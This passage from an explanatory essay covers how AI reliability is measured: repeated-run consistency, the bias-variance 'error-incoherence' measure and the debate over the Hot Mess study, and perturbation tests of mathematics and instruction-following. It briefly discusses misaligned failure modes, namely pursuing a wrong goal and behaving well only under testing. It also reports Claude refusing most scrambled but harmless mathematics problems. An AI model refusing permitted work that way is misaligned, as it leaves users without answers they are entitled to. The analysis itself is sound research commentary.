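A model's size is different from its strength, and studies disagree about how size affects consistency. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were at least as consistent as larger ones. Pinhanez and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, and Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between two models from the same family with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Rabanser and colleagues explain their result by saying that larger models have more ways of approaching a task. This would account for some of the disagreement, since a multiple-choice question leaves little room for different approaches. Sol was better than Luna but made fewer calls and examined fewer components.

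The root-cause result comes from one pair of models, 90 incidents and three runs of each. On Luna, the three runs of the code-writing agent scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so figures from this sample are fairly imprecise. A fall in unreliability from around 34% to around 8% is too large to be this kind of noise, but whether it would hold for other models and tasks is an open question.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

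Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately may be unnecessary if stronger models become more consistent anyway. In its simplest form, the objection is that a model with 100% accuracy always succeeds, so it is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence.

They reply that this is true only as agents approach perfection. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. It therefore matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks every run, because only then can its developers find and fix the problem or keep the agent away from those tasks.

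The tracker's data support this at middling accuracy. Three agents with accuracies of 49.9%, 50.3% and 52.8% have outcome consistencies of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73, so accuracy alone would have predicted their consistency poorly. But the objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because accuracy starts to constrain consistency long before it reaches 100%. Three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80% differ in outcome consistency by only 0.06, and at 95% accuracy no agent could score below 0.81. As accuracy rises, we therefore learn less from measuring outcome consistency separately. This isn't true of all the other metrics, since an agent with high accuracy on the original wording of a test may still do much worse when someone rewords it.

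Small failure rates also add up over many tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents acting alone where mistakes are serious would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

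Showing that a system is highly reliable by repeating a task takes many runs. Five successes in a row are weak evidence, because a system with a 95% chance of success on each run manages that 77% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99.9% of the time on a given task takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for 99.999% it takes about 300,000.

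## Whether errors are random or systematic

Repeated runs can also show whether a system makes the same mistake each time. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10. One model always answers 12, and another answers 8 on half of its attempts and 12 on the rest. Both are always off by 2, but the first model's error is systematic, while the second model's changes from run to run.

Statisticians separate the two with the bias-variance decomposition. Bias is the distance from a system's average answer to the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance from its individual answers to their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

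error = bias² + variance

The model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. The one that alternates between 8 and 12 averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 4. A model that alternated between 10 and 14 would have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, for a total error of 8.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

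error-incoherence = variance / error

If the correct answer is 10, variance makes up 0% of the error for a model that always answers 12, 100% for one that alternates between 8 and 12, and 50% for one that alternates between 10 and 14. For a whole test, this share is the summed variance of all the questions divided by their summed error.

Textbooks usually apply the decomposition to a training procedure by training many models and comparing them. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one finished model many times. A mistake that the model always repeats therefore counts as bias even if another model trained on the same data would have avoided it, so we cannot tell from the decomposition alone whether the data caused the mistake.

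### What the study measured

Hägele and colleagues studied whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, like a "hot mess". They did the work in mid-2025, mostly through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

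| Task | What changed between attempts | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), multiple choice | sampling, and the worked examples in the prompt | distance from the right answer |
| SWE-bench, repairing faults in software | sampling | failed unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) |
| Safety questions, multiple choice | sampling | distance from the answer labelled as desirable |
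| Safety questions, open-ended | sampling | none, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning |
| Imitating an optimizer | the starting point | distance from the target |

The language tasks used at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, the attempts were split into three for each of ten sets of worked examples, so some of the variance on those tests reflects sensitivity to the prompt. Thirty attempts gave stable totals for a whole test but not stable results for individual questions.

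On GPQA, they asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for a probability for each option rather than a single letter. They measured error by the negative logarithm of the probability on the right option, which is 0 for full confidence in the right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. This error splits in a similar way:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The right answer is y, f is the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ is a geometric average of its answers. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. Hägele and colleagues got similar results with the Brier score, which uses ordinary squared distances between probabilities.

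A model that assigned a 25% probability to each of four options on every attempt would have an error-incoherence of 0. Its error would count as entirely systematic, even though the equal probabilities would only reflect uncertainty about the answer.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench, and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every task. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

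Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, on both GPQA and SWE-bench.

By contrast, deliberately giving models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

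The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models. In the revised blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

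Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in a more controlled experiment. They trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose. The networks always chose the most probable token, so the variance is between starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same problem. Their bias also differs from having a wrong goal, because a small network that stalls halfway to the target isn't moving towards a different one.

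The study also includes a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, first published in a 2023 post. Four people listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence and six more by coherence, and those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The survey is small, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the post, points out that he sent it to his friends. The survey also asked how well an entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals, so it cannot confirm a trend in how much a model's errors vary.

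### Pass-or-fail scoring

Error-incoherence has a simple meaning when each attempt either passes or fails. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1 and a system with success probability p has an average score of p. Then

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single problem, then, error-incoherence equals the success rate (except at p = 1, where there is no error to divide). If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 50% to 90%, purely because it fails less often.

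For a whole test, error-incoherence is the sum of p(1 − p) over all problems divided by the sum of (1 − p). This is the chance that a second, independent attempt at a problem would succeed after a failed one. In the first section's example, it is 0 for system A, whose results never change between runs, and 50% for system B, which solves every problem half the time. Error-incoherence cannot exceed the system's accuracy. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the product of the failure rate and error-incoherence.

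This derivation applies exactly to the SWE-bench results, because Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test as a pass or a failure. Their figure is the chance that a failed unit test would pass on another run, weighted so that tasks with many tests don't dominate. The multiple-choice safety questions use a different formula, but if a question has only two options and the model picks one, the result still depends only on the success rate. The derivation doesn't apply to the optimizer experiment, the open-ended answers, or the results where models stated probabilities.

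On SWE-bench, models failed more unit tests as they took more actions, and their error-incoherence rose. The higher failure rate alone does not explain this rise. Under pass-or-fail scoring, if every unit test in a group had the same pass rate, a lower pass rate would mean lower error-incoherence. A larger share of the failures on long tasks must therefore have come from tests that the model sometimes passed. The evidence is weakest for o3-mini, which had the steepest rise in error-incoherence but also completed a larger share of tasks when it took more actions.

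The effect of success rates is a bigger problem for claims about model size, because larger models usually succeed more often. That alone raises error-incoherence on any problem they still sometimes fail.

### Objections to the study

In everyday English, an incoherent person is confused or works against their own aims. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the paper's technical term means something different. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, so it counts as highly incoherent even though it is almost always right. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

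Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but defends the measure. He says it describes what a system's failures look like, while the total error describes how common they are. He argues that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do not try to change how it divides into bias and variance. He also says the link with task length is much more robust than any link with model size. He and his co-authors have since replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of the paper and revised the blog post, parts of which he concedes were sloppy.

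The new name helps because researchers use "coherence" for several unrelated properties. *Latent Coherence* (2026), for example, tests whether a model's probability judgments together obey the laws of probability. In that sense, the two most coherent models reasoned the least, and prompts that drew out more reasoning did not change the models' coherence.

A second objection on LessWrong concerns the comparison of longer and shorter attempts. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two answers, while a longer chain could support several. Longer attempts would then reach more varied answers because of the structure of the question, whichever model answered. An attempt that runs into difficulty may also become both longer and less predictable, so that the difficulty, rather than the length, causes the variation.

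This objection succeeds against the claim that longer reasoning makes errors more random. The study's own budget experiment also counts against that claim, since larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. But there is still a correlation, because when these models reasoned for unusually long on a question, their errors were less likely to repeat. This is useful to know when deciding whether to try again.

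The claims about advanced AI have much weaker support. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that models' outputs vary more on complex tasks but argues that this cannot support such conclusions about how AI will fail. The measure requires a known right answer, which many real settings lack. The study also provides little evidence about a system that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. Sohl-Dickstein points out that such a system's failures would count as bias, but that holds only if the tests catch them.

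### Whether wrong answers repeat

A success rate treats all wrong answers alike, but a model that fails a multiple-choice question can pick the same wrong option every time or a different one. If a model answers with a single letter, its error-incoherence on one question, using the Brier score, is

p + (1 − p)(1 − c) / 2

where c is the chance that two of its wrong answers match. When they always match, this is p, as in pass-or-fail scoring. Otherwise it is higher.

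Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers to the same problem match in two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Each model used the same weights in both modes, so differences in training could not explain the results. He ran each model eight times on every problem in five benchmarks. Turning reasoning on made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%. The pattern persisted among only the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

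This need not contradict the results on reasoning length. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning. The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model solves a question 40% of the time, and reasoning raises c from 59% to 77%. If its success rate stays the same, its error-incoherence falls from 52% to 47%. But if reasoning also raises its success rate to 60%, error-incoherence rises to 65%, even though its wrong answers have become more alike.

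Newer models also repeat their mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs failed on the same image, their wrong sequences were identical 47% of the time for GPT-5.4, 42% for Kimi K3 and 74% for GLM-4.6V. Random mistakes would rarely match, because there are many possible sequences.

The evidence from *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, is less clear. It poses each question twice, with different sets of documents. The second answer was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong first answer as after a right one. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, but this ratio alone doesn't show that. Suppose an agent always solved half of the questions and had a 50% chance of being right each time on the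 others. All its errors would be random, but it would be wrong 50% of the time after an error and 17% of the time after a success, a ratio of 3.0.

The kind of error determines whether combining several attempts will help. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance are equal on a single attempt, averaging eight attempts cuts error-incoherence from 50% to 11% and total error by 44%. Averaging is impractical for many agents because they cannot undo an action and try it again.

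A majority vote among a model's answers can be less accurate than a single answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right only 35% of the time. The vote's accuracy approaches zero as the number of attempts grows, so voting turns a variable error into a systematic one. Althoubi's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this backfire and measures it with votes among 64 attempts. It affected 56.6% of the problems in GPQA's hardest subset for one small model and 65.7% for another.

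These calculations assume that a model has fixed chances of giving each answer to a question and that attempts are independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on sets of attempts in which the most common answer was wrong. For five open models, fixed chances explained almost all the agreement among attempts. For GPT-4.1, they explained 81–93% on GPQA's hardest subset but only 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different procedure, so its lower percentages may not reflect a difference between the models.

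### What the split adds to a success rate

Across many problems, error-incoherence shows whether the system's failures occur on problems it can sometimes solve, which accuracy alone does not show. On a single pass-or-fail problem, it gives no information beyond the success rate.

Error-incoherence can also rank models differently from other measures of consistency. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between problems. On a pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals accuracy × (1 − ICC). The paper reports results from running agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, the set of web-browsing and reasoning tasks from the Princeton study. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, compared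 with 44.2% and 0.629 for GPT-5. The paper concludes that GPT-5 was more consistent, but GPT-5 also had the higher error-incoherence, at about 16% compared with 5%. GPT-4o failed most of these tasks nearly every time, so trying again would seldom have helped.

The two OpenAI models in Bi and colleagues' study of software failures showed the opposite trend. Based on their accuracy and share of mixed results with the code-writing agent, a second attempt would succeed on just over a third of Luna's failures but only about a fifth of those of Sol, the stronger model. One explanation that fits both cases is that a weak system's failures become more recoverable as it starts to solve some problems some of the time. As it improves further, it solves most of those problems every time, and its remaining failures are mainly on problems it never solves. This would also help explain why error-incoherence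 rose with model size on the hardest MMLU questions and fell on the easy ones. Faulty answer keys could add to the fall, since a good model will consistently be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect.

An error-incoherence well above zero on a pass-or-fail test is evidence that reliability comes in degrees on individual problems. It doesn't show how many problems the system solves only some of the time, even when we also know the accuracy. Suppose one system always solves a quarter of the problems, never solves another quarter, and solves the remaining half 50% of the time. Another solves half of the problems 85% of the time and the rest 15% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50% and an error-incoherence of about 25%, but the first system's results vary on half of the problems and the second's vary on all of them.

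## Rewording or altering a problem that the system can solve

Researchers use perturbation testing to check whether a system's success on a problem depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a story. They alter the problem while keeping the procedure that solves it, then compare the system's accuracy on the two versions. Rerunning the unaltered problem can't show this dependence, because it only measures how much the system's answers vary when the problem stays the same.

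In an invented problem, Mara fills 6 trays with 12 seedlings each, then sells 20 seedlings. How many does she have left? The answer is 6 × 12 − 20 = 52.

| Change | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names and objects | Tomas fills 6 crates with 12 jars each, then sells 20 jars. | 52 |
| Numbers | Mara fills 7 trays with 13 seedlings each, then sells 25. | 66 |
| Irrelevant detail | Mara fills 6 trays with 12 seedlings each, then sells 20. Five of the seedlings are shorter than the rest. | 52 |

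A system that has the general rule should solve all of these versions, but different failures suggest different faults. If new names regularly cause failures, the system's success depends on what the problem is about. If it fails on the new numbers, it may have memorised the answer 52, or it may have chosen the right operations and made an arithmetic mistake. If it answers 47 to the last version, it has subtracted the five short seedlings. It may be copying the method from problems in which every number matters, or it may have read the remark to mean that those five don't count.

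### Counting broken and fixed problems

With matched pairs, a tester can count the problems that a change broke, meaning the system solved only the original, and those it fixed, meaning the system solved only the altered version. The fall in accuracy is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 1,000 school mathematics problems, each paired with a version that had different names and numbers. The changes broke 18 problems and fixed 5, so accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%.

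The number of broken problems is misleading by itself. A system with a 90% chance of solving each version of every problem would break 9% of the pairs (solving only the original) and fix another 9% (solving only the altered version), even though the change made no difference. In Kutakh's data, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the pairs were independent. But they aren't fully independent, because the altered problems come from only 100 originals, and one awkward original can account for several breaks.

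Testing only the problems that a system has already solved can make it seem that altering them lowers accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of solving each problem, whether original or altered. If a tester runs each original once and keeps only the problems it solved, accuracy on the originals is 100% because the failures were removed, while accuracy on the altered versions is 80%. Running each original several times avoids this.

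### GSM-Symbolic and the claim of pattern matching

Much of the current argument goes back to *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by researchers at Apple (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, arranged them in 50 sets that each contained one version of every problem, and tested 25 models.

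Scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the altered ones. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names did. The largest falls, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. New names and numbers barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, but irrelevant clauses cut it from 94.9% to 63.0%.

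Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that these models could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. They also suspected that some GSM8K problems had leaked into that data. A leak would inflate the scores on the original problems, but it wouldn't show that the models can't reason. A model that scored 95% on leaked problems and 85% on fresh versions would still solve 85% of the problems it hadn't seen.

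Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) questioned the statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* and called for more rigorous analysis in research of this kind. The variation between sets, for instance, is no greater than random failures would produce. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%. If its failures fell at random across all versions of all problems, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. If it always failed on the same 20 templates, the sets would not differ at all. For models at about this level, gaps of 12 and 15 points therefore show only that they solved some versions of a problem and failed others.

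*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models. Its analysis let difficulty vary between templates, so it did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant fall in accuracy. The paper also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple paper had denied. After adjusting for the size of the numbers, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

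The other 12 models may not have been robust, because with only 100 original problems, a real fall of a few points can easily miss statistical significance. The fact that so many models did worse on the altered versions also suggests a real effect, though larger numbers in those versions could have lowered all their scores.

The eight models didn't all seem to fail for the same reason. Phi-2's drop in performance disappeared when it wrote its solution as a program, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

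They inferred these causes from the models' answers and describe them as hypotheses. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that GSM-Symbolic and related tests show that a model fails, but not where in its internal computation the failure occurs.

### Irrelevant clauses and ambiguous ones

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy, but it is hard to write a clause that is both tempting and clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style, giving 945 usable problems. Accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause might reasonably affect the answer, and rated only 117 as irrelevant. On the problems with those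 clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One clause that passed described a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the question was about a smaller order. One that failed mentioned that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, so a reader had two possible prices to choose from.

The post concludes that the 2024 findings were valid for the models of their time but no longer describe the best ones. Its own data suggest that the findings may not have been fully valid even then. The post used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared, and GPT-4o's fall also disappeared after the audit. If the original clauses were similar to the new ones, much of the fall in 2024 may have come from ambiguity in the problems.

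The audit's sample of 117 problems is too small to rule out a fall of a few points. A second auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, kept 36% of the clauses where the first kept 12%, and the two often disagreed. A strict auditor may also throw out the irrelevant but tempting clauses that the test needs. Human solvers would be a better standard, because a clause that misleads most careful people is a poor test of a model.

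Even an unaltered problem can have this fault. In Kutakh's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed one problem on every attempt, whether it reasoned in words or in code. The problem is about the cost of filling a 111-foot flower bed with plants that grow 12 inches wide, leaving 1.5 feet between them. Kutakh attributes the failure to a basic misunderstanding. But the model's usual answer, $162, follows from reading 1.5 feet as the gap between the edges of neighbouring plants. That reading is at least as natural as taking it to be the distance between their centres, which gives the official answer of $342.

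### Scrambled competition problems

School problems are now too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and alters their text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes replace words with defined substitutes or insert pairs of "not" that cancel out. Others reverse the order of words or letters, mix in the text of a second problem, or write the text back and forth across a grid. Where a change needs decoding, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it.

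| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly refusals |
| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is too closely fitted to ordinary text. They may be right, but a model has to decode the altered problems before it can reason about them. Many tokens are whole words, so separating every letter gives a model very unfamiliar input. Qwen3-30B scored 0% on two changes of this kind, while all the models did fairly well when words were substituted. A model could therefore fail the altered problems without being bad at reasoning, just as someone good at algebra would fail an exam printed in mirror writing if they couldn't read it.

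The limit on answer length also affected the scores, because the researchers stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and marked unfinished answers wrong. When the problem's text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

To remove the decoding step, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when it followed others than when it appeared alone. In the models the researchers could inspect, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention (the weighting that determines how much earlier tokens influence the next one) to the earlier, irrelevant problems. This fits their explanation that a model's own reasoning text interferes with what follows, but it doesn't show that this attention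 caused the errors.

Claude's result needs a different explanation, because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suggest that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get around its restrictions. A model's accuracy on the altered problems is the share it attempts multiplied by its accuracy on those attempts. A model that solves 96% of the original problems would therefore score 48% on the altered ones if it refused half of them and solved 96% of the rest, or if it attempted them all and got half as many right as before.

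Claude's 52% fall is therefore poor evidence about its mathematical ability. The model is still unreliable for someone who needs an answer, but the remedy would be to change what it refuses. Leaving refusals out of the calculation can also mislead, because a model that refuses the hardest layouts would then look better than it is. Reporting refusals, unfinished answers and wrong answers separately avoids both problems.

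A model can also seem to reason badly when its problem is with the format. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked solutions, Llama-3-8B returned many empty answers. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) presented the same problems to five models as stories, equations in words and equations in symbols. Some models that had done badly before showed considerable ability when allowed to answer with a program, but models also failed in new ways, by breaking the required format or writing code that did not run. Some remained sensitive to how a problem was presented even when their code worked.

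### Large falls on single problems

Averages like those for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can hide large falls in accuracy on particular problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe a competition to predict from a model's internal workings whether it will still solve an olympiad problem after the problem is altered. They published examples of the falls they had found.

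| Model | Change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | rewording | 100% to 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | typing errors | 60% to 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | new names | 60% to 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | new subject matter | 60% to 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | irrelevant detail | 60% to 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | typing errors | 60% to 30% |

Each row covers a single problem, and all four Qwen3.5 rows use the same one. These are chosen examples, so they show that large falls can happen but not how common they are. The round figures suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from six successes to three, or a larger fall with the same total number of successes, would happen by chance about 18% of the time. For GPT-5.2's fall from ten to six, the probability is about 4%, which is still weak evidence if the organisers picked it from many comparisons.

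Two other falls, from 100% to 10%, came from removing information so that the problem had no solution. Removing information tests whether a model notices that a problem can't be solved, which is a different skill from solving the same problem in a new form.

The competition's own rules are stricter than these examples. Štefánik and colleagues plan to leave out problems that a model doesn't solve consistently in their original form, along with changes whose effect is unclear. Early attempts at the prediction task had limited success. In a trial on one 8-billion-parameter model, a method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

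### Ten related instructions

The same approach works for tasks other than mathematics. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine "cousins" of each prompt to make a test called IFEval++. Three cousins reword the prompt, three add a compatible requirement, and three change a requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The main score, reliable@10, is the percentage of original prompts for which a model satisfies both the prompt and all nine of its cousins. It resembles pass^10, but each of the ten attempts is at a different prompt.

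GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, with 95.9% on the original prompts and a reliable@10 of 78.4. Dong and colleagues describe the difference as an 18.3% decline, but reliable@10 would be only 66 if GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of satisfying each prompt. Unless the cousin prompts were easier than the originals, its failures must have been concentrated in certain groups of prompts.

Systems of the same size can differ in reliability. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, both have 70 billion parameters, but they scored 71.0 and 57.1 on reliable@10. Their accuracies on the original prompts were only four to seven points apart. The wider gap on reliable@10 need not reflect a separate skill, because requiring ten successes magnifies small differences in accuracy. Gemma-3-27B is better evidence that reliable@10 measures something besides accuracy, because it ranked 17th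 of the 26 open models on accuracy and 7th on reliable@10.

Size can't explain the gap between the Llama models, so Dong and colleagues point to training. This is plausible, but comparing two finished models can't show which part of the training was responsible. A developer may change the data, the training method and the amount of training between releases, and the newer model may have been trained on prompts like those in IFEval.

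They also ran a more controlled experiment, training copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two different sets of examples. Training on general instructions slightly lowered the model's reliability, while training on new cousin prompts, also based on IFEval, steadily raised its reliable@10 to more than 45. Since both copies started from the same model, the training examples must have made the difference. But the second set also included answers from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed a check, so part of the gain may have come from better answers rather than practice on related prompts. The experiment also concerns following instructions about format, which requires little reasoning.

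### Gradual decline or particular weaknesses

On the graded view, accuracy should fall gradually as changes take a problem further from a system's training material. A system with a general rule should be unaffected by most changes and fail only when something prevents it from applying the rule. Both predictions are hard to test because researchers have no agreed measure of the size of a change.

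Golikov and colleagues wrote the AIME 2024 problems into grids of letters. When the text ran back and forth along the rows, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems and Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen about 1%. The two tasks are similar for a person with a pencil, but they differ for a language model because the rows keep many words intact (half of them backwards), while the columns put neighbouring letters on different lines.

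Most of the evidence suggests that the kind of change matters more than its size. Changing names usually lowers accuracy less than changing numbers, and most models on IFEval++ handled rewording better than added or changed requirements. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a test of mathematics problems in Bangla, also found large differences between kinds of change. But one of its harder changes added an operation, which changes the solution procedure, so a fall in accuracy there may only mean that the new problem is harder.

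A system can use a general rule and still have particular weaknesses, if those weaknesses disappear when their cause is removed, as phi-2's did when it could write code. A gradual decline in accuracy is also weaker evidence against a rule than it seems, because a system that uses a rule may still have a small chance of misreading each altered word. Its accuracy would then fall steadily as more words were altered.

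A small change can also alter a result without making the problem any harder. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for texts of at most, at least or around a given number of words, and raised the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Moving from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, although any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. The failures could mean that the model has no general rule for word limits. They could also mean that it was close to failing at both limits, since even a trivial change in the prompt can lead a model to a different output, much as a rerun can. Telling these explanations apart would take many runs at each limit, to see whether the success probability itself changes.

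The clearest evidence against a general rule would be a change that adds no work or ambiguity but reliably lowers the success probability on a problem the system otherwise always solves. GPT-5.2's drop after a rewording would be such evidence if it persisted over many more attempts. On school mathematics, changing both names and numbers lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so any such weakness has little effect on problems of that kind.

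## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A system can get the right answer every time by a faulty method. The answer to the seedling problem was 6 × 12 − 20 = 52. Suppose a system writes that 6 × 12 is 62, and then that 62 − 20 is 52. The first step is ten too low and the second ten too high, so the final answer is right. If the system makes the same two mistakes on every run, its pass^k is 100% for any k. With other numbers, the mistakes would probably no longer cancel.

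Real solutions contain similar accidents. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that found the wrong values for two numbers but still got the right answer, because the problem asked only for their sum, and 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. In another example, a model solved a wrong equation to get x = −827 and then wrote x = 73, the correct answer, in the next step.

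An error in a chain of thought does not always undermine the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 chains of thought that contained a mistake but reached the correct answer. Eight of the mistakes were in lines of thought that the model was only exploring or later repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that could not affect the conclusion. Only two broke the argument for the answer. By contrast, *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers olympiad mathematics, attributes most flawed solutions to logical fallacies and guessing. A measure such as CoT-Pass@K, which treats an attempt as successful only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct, therefore depends on which errors the marker counts.

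### Different reasons for the same verdict

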